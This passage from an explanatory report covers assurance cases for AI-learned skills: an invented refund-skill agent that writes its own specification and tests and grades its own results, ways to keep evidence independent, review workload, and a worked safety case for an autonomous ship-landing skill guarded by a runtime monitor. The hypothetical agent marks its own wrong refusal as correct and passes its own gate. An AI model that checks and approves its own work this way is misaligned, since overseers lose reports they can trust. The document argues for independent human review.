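Interest in the idea has outpaced the evidence for it. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) quote a suggestion in the Federal Aviation Administration's AI roadmap that similar tools could generate certification documents automatically. The two NASA researchers set out to check whether such proposals had any scientific support.

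A shop that wants a model to check its assurance cases for flaws needs to know how often the model misses one. Suppose the shop plants one flaw in each of 50 cases and the model finds 45. The observed miss rate is 10 percent, but with so few cases the shop can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 20 percent. The shop should also include some sound cases in the test, because a model that flags everything would find every planted flaw but waste the clerks' time.

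An assurance case may be useful because of the work of writing it. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from people who do so despite struggling. A model could spare those who succeed despite the struggle a lot of tedious work, but it could deprive the others of the effort that makes them understand the system. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers think, which automation could prevent. Bloomfield expects that engineers will have to justify using AI for this work for now, but may later have to justify not using it.

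It makes sense for people to write the claim and their own list of hazards before they see the model's version. The model can then suggest hazards they missed, assemble the argument and link it to the test results. This way, people who know the shop do the part that requires that knowledge, which takes them perhaps an hour.

### One misreading in every item

An agent can write the skill, its specification and its tests as well as the argument, and can also grade the results. Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but the agent takes this to mean 30 days from the order. It writes a skill and a specification that both count from the order date, and bases the tests' expected answers on the specification. A customer whose parcel took ten days to arrive asks for a refund 25 days after delivery, which is 35 days after the order. The skill wrongly refuses the refund, and the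 agent marks the refusal correct because it matches the expected answer.

The assurance case for this skill would have evidence for every claim, but all of that evidence would be wrong in the same way. Cho and Gupta would mark such results as dependent so that nobody counts them as independent confirmation.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 skills, of which 100 are wrong: 60 because of slips, such as a missing decimal point, and 40 because the agent misread the policy. The agent's own tests catch 57 of the slips and none of the misreadings, so 43 faulty skills pass. More tests from the agent could catch at most the three remaining slips. A clerk who caught only half of the 43 would leave about 22.

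The clerk helps so much because a person is less likely to have made the agent's mistake. Correlation between tests reduces the effective sample, but this problem is worse because no number of the agent's own tests could reveal the misreading. An assurance case can at least show where to look for it, because the step from the shop's policy to the agent's specification needs a sideclaim that the two mean the same thing. A clerk can check a one-page specification against the policy in a few minutes, before anybody runs a test.

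### What independence requires

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes three ways to separate the evidence for an action from the agent that took it. The first is to check the agent's work with something it did not write and cannot change, such as an older set of tests. The second is to keep the agent away from the approval rules, the logs and the list of known gaps. The third is to have somebody else try to prove the claim wrong. In Dykstra's view, two models with the same prompts, tools and data add little independence, and decisions with more serious consequences need stronger separation.

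For the refund skill, this could mean the following:

| Part of the case | If the agent does everything | A more independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | It infers them from the policy | A clerk writes or approves them first |
| Tests | It invents requests and answers | Past requests, with outcomes settled by a supervisor |
| Verdict | It grades its own results | Bank records, plus a clerk for a random sample |
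| Objections | It lists doubts about its own work | Somebody who has read the policy but not the agent's argument |
| Approval | It passes its own gate | The manager who is accountable for losses |

These sources have faults too. Past outcomes reflect the clerks' bad habits. A bank statement shows how much the shop paid, but not whether the customer was entitled to it. A model from a different developer may share the first model's misreadings because both learned from similar text. Cho and Gupta treat the value of diverse sources as a hypothesis to test.

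The shop can plant 100 misreadings to test whether a second model catches what the first misses. Suppose each model misses 10. If their mistakes are independent, about one misreading should get past both. If eight get past both, the second model adds only two catches to the first model's 90, and the shop would do better to pay for a clerk's time.

### The cost of review

*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) points out that people still review safety arguments by hand, which takes expensive expertise. If an agent proposes 20 skills a day and each takes two hours to review in full, the work requires five full-time reviewers.

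Automated gates can reduce the load by rejecting weak candidates first. FinSkillOps promoted six of its 33 candidates. At that rate, between three and four of the 20 would reach a person each day, and reviewing them would take about seven hours. If the shop has already approved an argument for that class of skills, a reviewer may need only 15 minutes to check what is different about each one, or about an hour a day. The reviewer should still expect a higher share of skills that fool the checker than usual, because the gates will have removed the bad candidates that don't.

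Some skills are not worth reviewing. If a skill saves a clerk one minute per request, it takes 120 requests to make up for a two-hour review, which is five years for a task that comes up twice a month. The agent can instead keep the procedure as a draft and ask for approval each time.

When the review queue grows, leaving unreviewed skills unpromoted is safer than shortening the reviews, even if the agent then learns faster than the shop can use what it learns. Dykstra warns that people designed sign-offs and audits for work produced at human speed, and that attackers can exploit tired reviewers who face many small changes. The Nimrod's safety case got its final approval during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon.

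### Accountable partial understanding

No reviewer will fully understand every skill, however long the queue takes. Dykstra, who works at the defence research company RTX BBN Technologies, accepts this and proposes "accountable partial understanding" instead. An organisation's limited understanding of a system is accountable if it meets six conditions, which for the refund skill might look like this:

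- **Limited scope and stated assumptions:** the approval covers version 7, region A and refunds of up to $100.
- **Evidence that others can inspect:** the shop keeps the bank records and test logs as well as the model's summary.
- **Assigned responsibility:** a named manager accepts the remaining risk.
- **Visible unknowns:** the record states that nobody has tested refunds to gift cards.
- **Ability to act:** the clerk on duty can switch the skill off and knows when to do so.
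- **Maintenance over time:** a change to the payment system triggers a new review.

A good assurance case already contains most of this. Dykstra puts more emphasis on who is responsible, because a colleague who approves a bad change can be questioned and disciplined, whereas nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation decides who is. Dykstra expects this approach to turn some unknown dangers into ones an organisation can name and monitor, although others will stay unknown. The proposal is only conceptual so far.

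It does include two things an organisation can measure: whether each claim behind an action leads back to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person, and how long the organisation takes to notice that old evidence no longer applies. To measure the delay, the shop could change a permission in a copy of its system without warning and time how long a person or software takes to suspend the skill. If the skill pays 30 refunds an hour and the suspension takes eight hours, the shop would make 240 payments, worth up to $24,000, without valid evidence.

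The loss of the Nimrod suggests that making unknowns visible is not enough. BAE's reports listed the open hazards, and particular people were responsible for reading those reports. A shop could have its software block promotion while any serious unknown remains open. Even that might not have saved the Nimrod, because the project team dealt with hazard H73 by wrongly classing it as tolerable. Whoever closes an unknown should therefore have to attach the evidence, and somebody else should have to read it before the software lifts the block.

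## One learned skill taken through the whole case

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years, but a case for one narrow skill can fit on a page. The example below is invented. An uncrewed helicopter has learned, mostly in simulation, to land on the deck of a moving ship. Its owner has to decide whether to use version 4 of the skill in service. Nobody stands on the deck during a landing, so a bad one could wreck the helicopter but shouldn't hurt anyone.

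Real projects are close to this. Seapower Magazine's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026) reports the US Navy's announcement that a drone has landed on a pitching ship without GPS or a pilot. Its software recognises the ship through a camera and predicts how the deck will rise and fall. The Navy didn't say how many landings or failures there were, so the announcement can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

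Shankar, Prachand and colleagues (2026) give more detail in *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck*. Their 3.2-kilogram quadcopter learned to land on an indoor platform that replays recorded ship motion, rising and falling by up to 0.7 metres. It landed on the platform in all 51 trials. The team ran into several of the difficulties in the invented case.

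### The claim

The owner wants to claim that version 4, together with its monitor, makes at most one unsafe touchdown in 100 landings. The monitor watches each approach and makes the helicopter climb away from a bad one.

According to the Military Aviation Authority, arguing that an aircraft is acceptably safe first requires defining the aircraft, "acceptably safe", the type of operation and the environment. Here the aircraft is one model of helicopter with one camera. The operation is landing in daylight on the empty deck of one class of ship. The environment is waves of up to 2.5 metres and wind of up to 20 knots.

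"Unsafe touchdown" also needs a definition, and it is easy to pick a convenient one. Shankar and colleagues' software cuts the motors once the landing gear is within 7 centimetres of the platform, and they judge each landing by the vertical speed at that moment. By this measure, 49 of the 51 landings were within their limit of 0.5 metres per second. But the quadcopter falls unpowered the rest of the way. In the 20 trials where it navigated by camera, its average speed at contact was 0.63 metres per second. In three of those trials, its speed was under 0.1 metres per second when the motors stopped and about 0.9 when it hit the platform.

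Their choice is reasonable for judging the skill, which has no control after the motors stop, and they report both speeds. But the landing gear has to survive the higher speed, so under the invented claim, a touchdown is unsafe if the helicopter hits the deck at more than 1 metre per second, lands outside the marked circle, or tips or slides.

### The goal structure

A bad approach is one that would end in an unsafe touchdown if nothing interrupted it. The case has eleven nodes:

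1. Goal: version 4 and its monitor make at most one unsafe touchdown in 100 landings.
2. Context of node 1: the helicopter, ship, weather and empty deck described above.
3. Strategy supporting node 1: multiply the rate of bad approaches by the share of them that the monitor fails to stop.
4. Goal under node 3: the skill makes a bad approach at most one time in 10.
5. Solution supporting node 4: the landing test, 36 landings at sea with the monitor disconnected and no unsafe touchdown.
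6. Goal under node 3: the monitor fails to stop at most one in 10 staged bad approaches.
7. Solution supporting node 6: the interception test, 36 staged bad approaches, all of which end with the helicopter safely back in a hover.
8. Goal under node 3, serving as the sideclaim: the staged bad approaches resemble those that the skill really makes.
9. Solution supporting node 8: the comparison test, which sets the staged approaches beside every bad approach the skill has made in simulation or in flight.
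10. Goal under node 3: the records are accurate and come from version 4.
11. Solution supporting node 10: the tracking check, in which cameras on the ship measure each landing independently and an engineer confirms the software version.

The owner worked down from the claim to the tests. The Military Aviation Authority warns against working up from existing documents, because that produces an "apologetic" safety case, meaning the best argument the available evidence allows.

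None of this evidence exists when test flights begin, so they need their own safety case. The Authority asks for one, which can rely on experienced trial staff and tightly controlled conditions.

### 299 landings or 72 trials

The owner can support node 1 directly by testing complete landings with the monitor on. By the usual calculation, 95 percent confidence requires 299 landings without a failure.

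AIN's *MQ-8C Completes First Landing on U.S. Navy Ship* (2014) reports that the Navy's uncrewed MQ-8C helicopter made 32 take-offs and recoveries in a five-day test. At that pace, 299 landings would take about 47 days at sea. Airbus' *VSR700 autonomous take off and landing capabilities tested at sea* (2022) reports 150 autonomous launches and recoveries in one campaign, and its *VSR700 tested at sea in full operational configuration* (2023) reports 80 in another, for a total of 230, still short of 299. Weather may also limit testing. *MQ-8 Fire Scout*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), describes a 2022 sea test of the MQ-8C that the Navy cut short after seven days because of high seas and problems with the system's availability.

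The goal structure takes a cheaper route, based on this product:

Pr(unsafe touchdown) = Pr(bad approach) × Pr(monitor fails to stop it, given a bad approach)

If each factor is at most 1/10, the product is at most 1/100. To be 95 percent confident in both limits together, the owner needs 97.5 percent confidence in each, because the two 2.5 percent chances of error add up to 5 percent. By the same calculation as before, each part needs 36 failure-free trials, for a total of 72, which is 227 fewer than before. The 36 landings at sea would take less than six days at the MQ-8C's pace.

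The plan is strict. A skill that makes a bad approach in only one of every 50 landings, a fifth of the rate node 4 allows, still has a 52 percent chance of failing the landing test.

The team also has to produce the 36 bad approaches on purpose. If the skill makes one bad approach in every 10 attempts, waiting for 36 would take about 360 attempts, more than the direct route would take. To cause bad approaches, the team can push the helicopter sideways, delay its camera signal or start its descent at the wrong moment. If the tests are done over a padded platform on land, the helicopter may survive if the monitor fails.

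### Whether the monitor catches the skill's own mistakes

The product formula is always true, but its second factor concerns the bad approaches the skill actually makes, and the team measured that factor on bad approaches they invented. The case depends on node 8 to connect the two, and there are good reasons to doubt that node.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call it "illusory" to assess a learned controller and its monitor separately and multiply the results. They trained a simulated car to drive and gave it an emergency braking system with its own laser sensor. They then tested five successive versions of the driver on the same 2,400 scenarios. These are the results for two versions in the lightest traffic:

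| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

Training had removed many of the mistakes that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes were ones it couldn't. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the better driver made the car less safe, with 0.174 crashes per kilometre instead of 0.154. An engineer who assumed the monitor was as effective as before would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 percent too low. The car drove very badly throughout, and Terrosi and colleagues offer its figures only to show that the effect can happen. That is enough to rule out reusing the interception test for version 5 of the landing skill without checking it again.

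The problem occurred in the simulated car despite a separate sensor, but sharing a sensor adds another problem. Shankar and colleagues' landing skill and monitor both relied on the same estimate of vertical speed. In one camera trial, the estimate failed and read zero throughout the descent. The quadcopter was still descending at 0.543 metres per second, over the limit, when the motors stopped, and the monitor received no indication of a fault. In other trials, the estimate lagged by about half a second, and the monitor called off ten approaches, eight of them unnecessarily.

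The hypothetical helicopter's monitor should therefore use its own sensor to measure the aircraft's distance from the deck. Even then, heavy spray might block both sensors at once. Zhao and colleagues describe dividing a reliability target between two such channels as an open problem, because a hard case can make both fail.

The monitor also has to detect the right kind of problem. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check the operating conditions, monitors that reject inputs unlike the training data, and monitors that try to detect when the model is failing. It points out that a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. A badly timed descent can begin with an ordinary picture of the deck, so a monitor that reacts only to strange pictures would let it continue.

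The effect on the claim is easy to calculate. Let u be the share of the skill's bad approaches that are of kinds the team never staged, and suppose the monitor stops none of them. The limit on the rate of unsafe touchdowns is then

1/10 × [(1 − u) × 1/10 + u] = (1 + 9u) / 100

| Share of bad approaches of kinds never staged | Highest rate of unsafe touchdowns |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 1.45 in 100 |
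| 10% | 1.9 in 100 |
| 50% | 5.5 in 100 |
| All | 10 in 100 |

The 72-trial plan has no margin, so even a small share of unforeseen mistakes would invalidate the claim. If the team can't support node 8, it has to go back to testing complete landings. At best, its 36 test landings count towards the 299, provided the monitor wouldn't have interrupted any of them. The team then has 263 left to fly and can't count the 36 staged approaches, so the shortcut has added 36 trials instead of saving 227.

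A more careful plan would leave room for a few surprises. To allow for u of up to 5 percent, the skill can make a bad approach at most about once in 14.5 landings. With the 5 percent doubt split three ways, the team would need 58 clean landings, 39 successful interceptions, and 80 bad approaches by the skill itself, all of kinds already staged. The 80 bad approaches would have to come from a simulator, but the landings and interceptions would take 97 flights, about a third of 299.

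How useful this is depends on how closely the simulator matches the real system. In Shankar and colleagues' simulations, the median speed just before contact was 0.044 metres per second, while the real quadcopter averaged nearly 0.3 metres per second when its motors stopped. A simulator that omits a half-second sensor lag won't reproduce the bad approaches that the lag causes.

### Removing one item at a time

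The four tests are minimal evidence for the claim, since dropping any one of them weakens it:

| Test removed | What the other three still support |
|---|---|
| Landing test | At most 1 unsafe touchdown in 10, because every approach might be bad |
| Interception test | At most 1 in 10, because the monitor might stop nothing |
| Comparison test | At most 1 in 10, because the monitor might stop none of the skill's real mistakes |
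| Tracking check | No rate at all, because the records might understate the contact speed or come from version 3 |

Suppose the team also has logs of 150 clean landings by version 3, a review of the training code and a letter from the developer describing its quality procedures. These might make a reviewer more optimistic before the trials, but the argument doesn't use them, so leaving them out doesn't change the claim. An owner who could accept one unsafe touchdown in 10 could leave out much more, because that claim needs only 29 clean landings for 95 percent confidence, and no monitor.

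People are likely to cut the smallest or oddest test first, which can be a mistake. Imrie and colleagues also built a mathematical model of their simulated delivery vehicle from 5,000 runs. Neither the model nor the random trials revealed the problem, which appeared only in the 250 trials near the obstacle, the smallest set.

### The decision

Suppose version 4 passes all four tests. The owner is 95 percent confident in node 1 only if nodes 8 and 10 are certain. If a reviewer is 90 percent sure of node 8, that adds 10 percent doubt to the existing 5 percent, so the guaranteed confidence in node 1 is 85 percent.

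The owner can still promote the skill, starting with a stage that doesn't depend on node 8. The landing test alone supports an upper limit of one bad approach in 10. If the monitor were useless, 20 landings at that rate would cause two unsafe touchdowns on average. The owner decides that the ship could accept two damaged helicopters and promotes version 4 for 20 landings, with the monitor on, in the conditions of node 2. In any other conditions, a remote pilot lands the helicopter.

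Zhao and colleagues likewise allow an operator without enough evidence to carry the risk of a neural network under restrictions.

The owner withdraws the promotion if any of these things happens:

- The helicopter makes an unsafe touchdown. A skill that exactly meets the claim has an 18 percent chance of making at least one in 20 landings, so this doesn't refute the claim, but somebody has to find out why the monitor didn't step in.
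- The monitor calls off five or more of the first 20 approaches. If it called off one in 10 on average, this would happen only 4 percent of the time.
- The monitor calls off an approach for a reason that the team never staged. Node 8 is then in doubt.
- Anyone changes the skill, the monitor, the sensors or the class of ship.

If all 20 landings are clean, the owner can extend the promotion in steps. After 263 clean landings in service, the 36 test landings bring the total to 299, and the owner no longer needs node 8 for this version. A system that makes one unsafe touchdown in 1,000 landings has a 77 percent chance of completing 263 landings without one.

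The claim states that the deck is empty, so someone has to make sure it is. The Military Aviation Authority counts both activities and documents as evidence. A written order to clear the deck is weak evidence unless a crew member checks the deck before every landing.

### People on deck

Now suppose the crew want to stand by on deck so they can tie the helicopter down as soon as it lands. An unsafe touchdown could then kill someone, so the owner will accept at most one per million landings. Showing this through complete landings would require about 3 million trials without a failure, which would take nearly 1,300 years at the MQ-8C's pace.

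Splitting the claim makes each part easier to test, but the sideclaim then has to hold almost without exception. Suppose the skill makes a bad approach at most once in 1,000 landings, and the monitor misses no more than one in 1,000 of those. Showing each part at 97.5 percent confidence takes 3,688 clean trials, or 7,376 in all. But if one in 1,000 of the skill's bad approaches is of a kind that the monitor can't stop, the limit on unsafe touchdowns roughly doubles. The team would have to examine about 3,000 of the skill's real bad approaches to rule out that share at 95 percent confidence. Collecting that many would take about 3 million landings, at one per 1,000.

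Testing alone therefore can't support the promotion, and the owner should refuse it. The crew can wait behind a door until the rotors stop, and an interlock can keep the helicopter from descending while the door is open. If one landing in 100 is unsafe and somebody is on deck during one in 10,000, the two coincide once in a million landings, as long as unsafe landings are no more likely when somebody is there.

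An interlock is simple enough for engineers to analyse completely, and they can also test it quickly. To show with 97.5 percent confidence that it fails no more than once in 10,000 cycles, they need about 37,000 cycles without a failure. A rig that opens and closes the door every ten seconds would finish those in under five days. The interlock can't detect a sailor who was already outside when the door closed, so somebody still has to count the crew back in.
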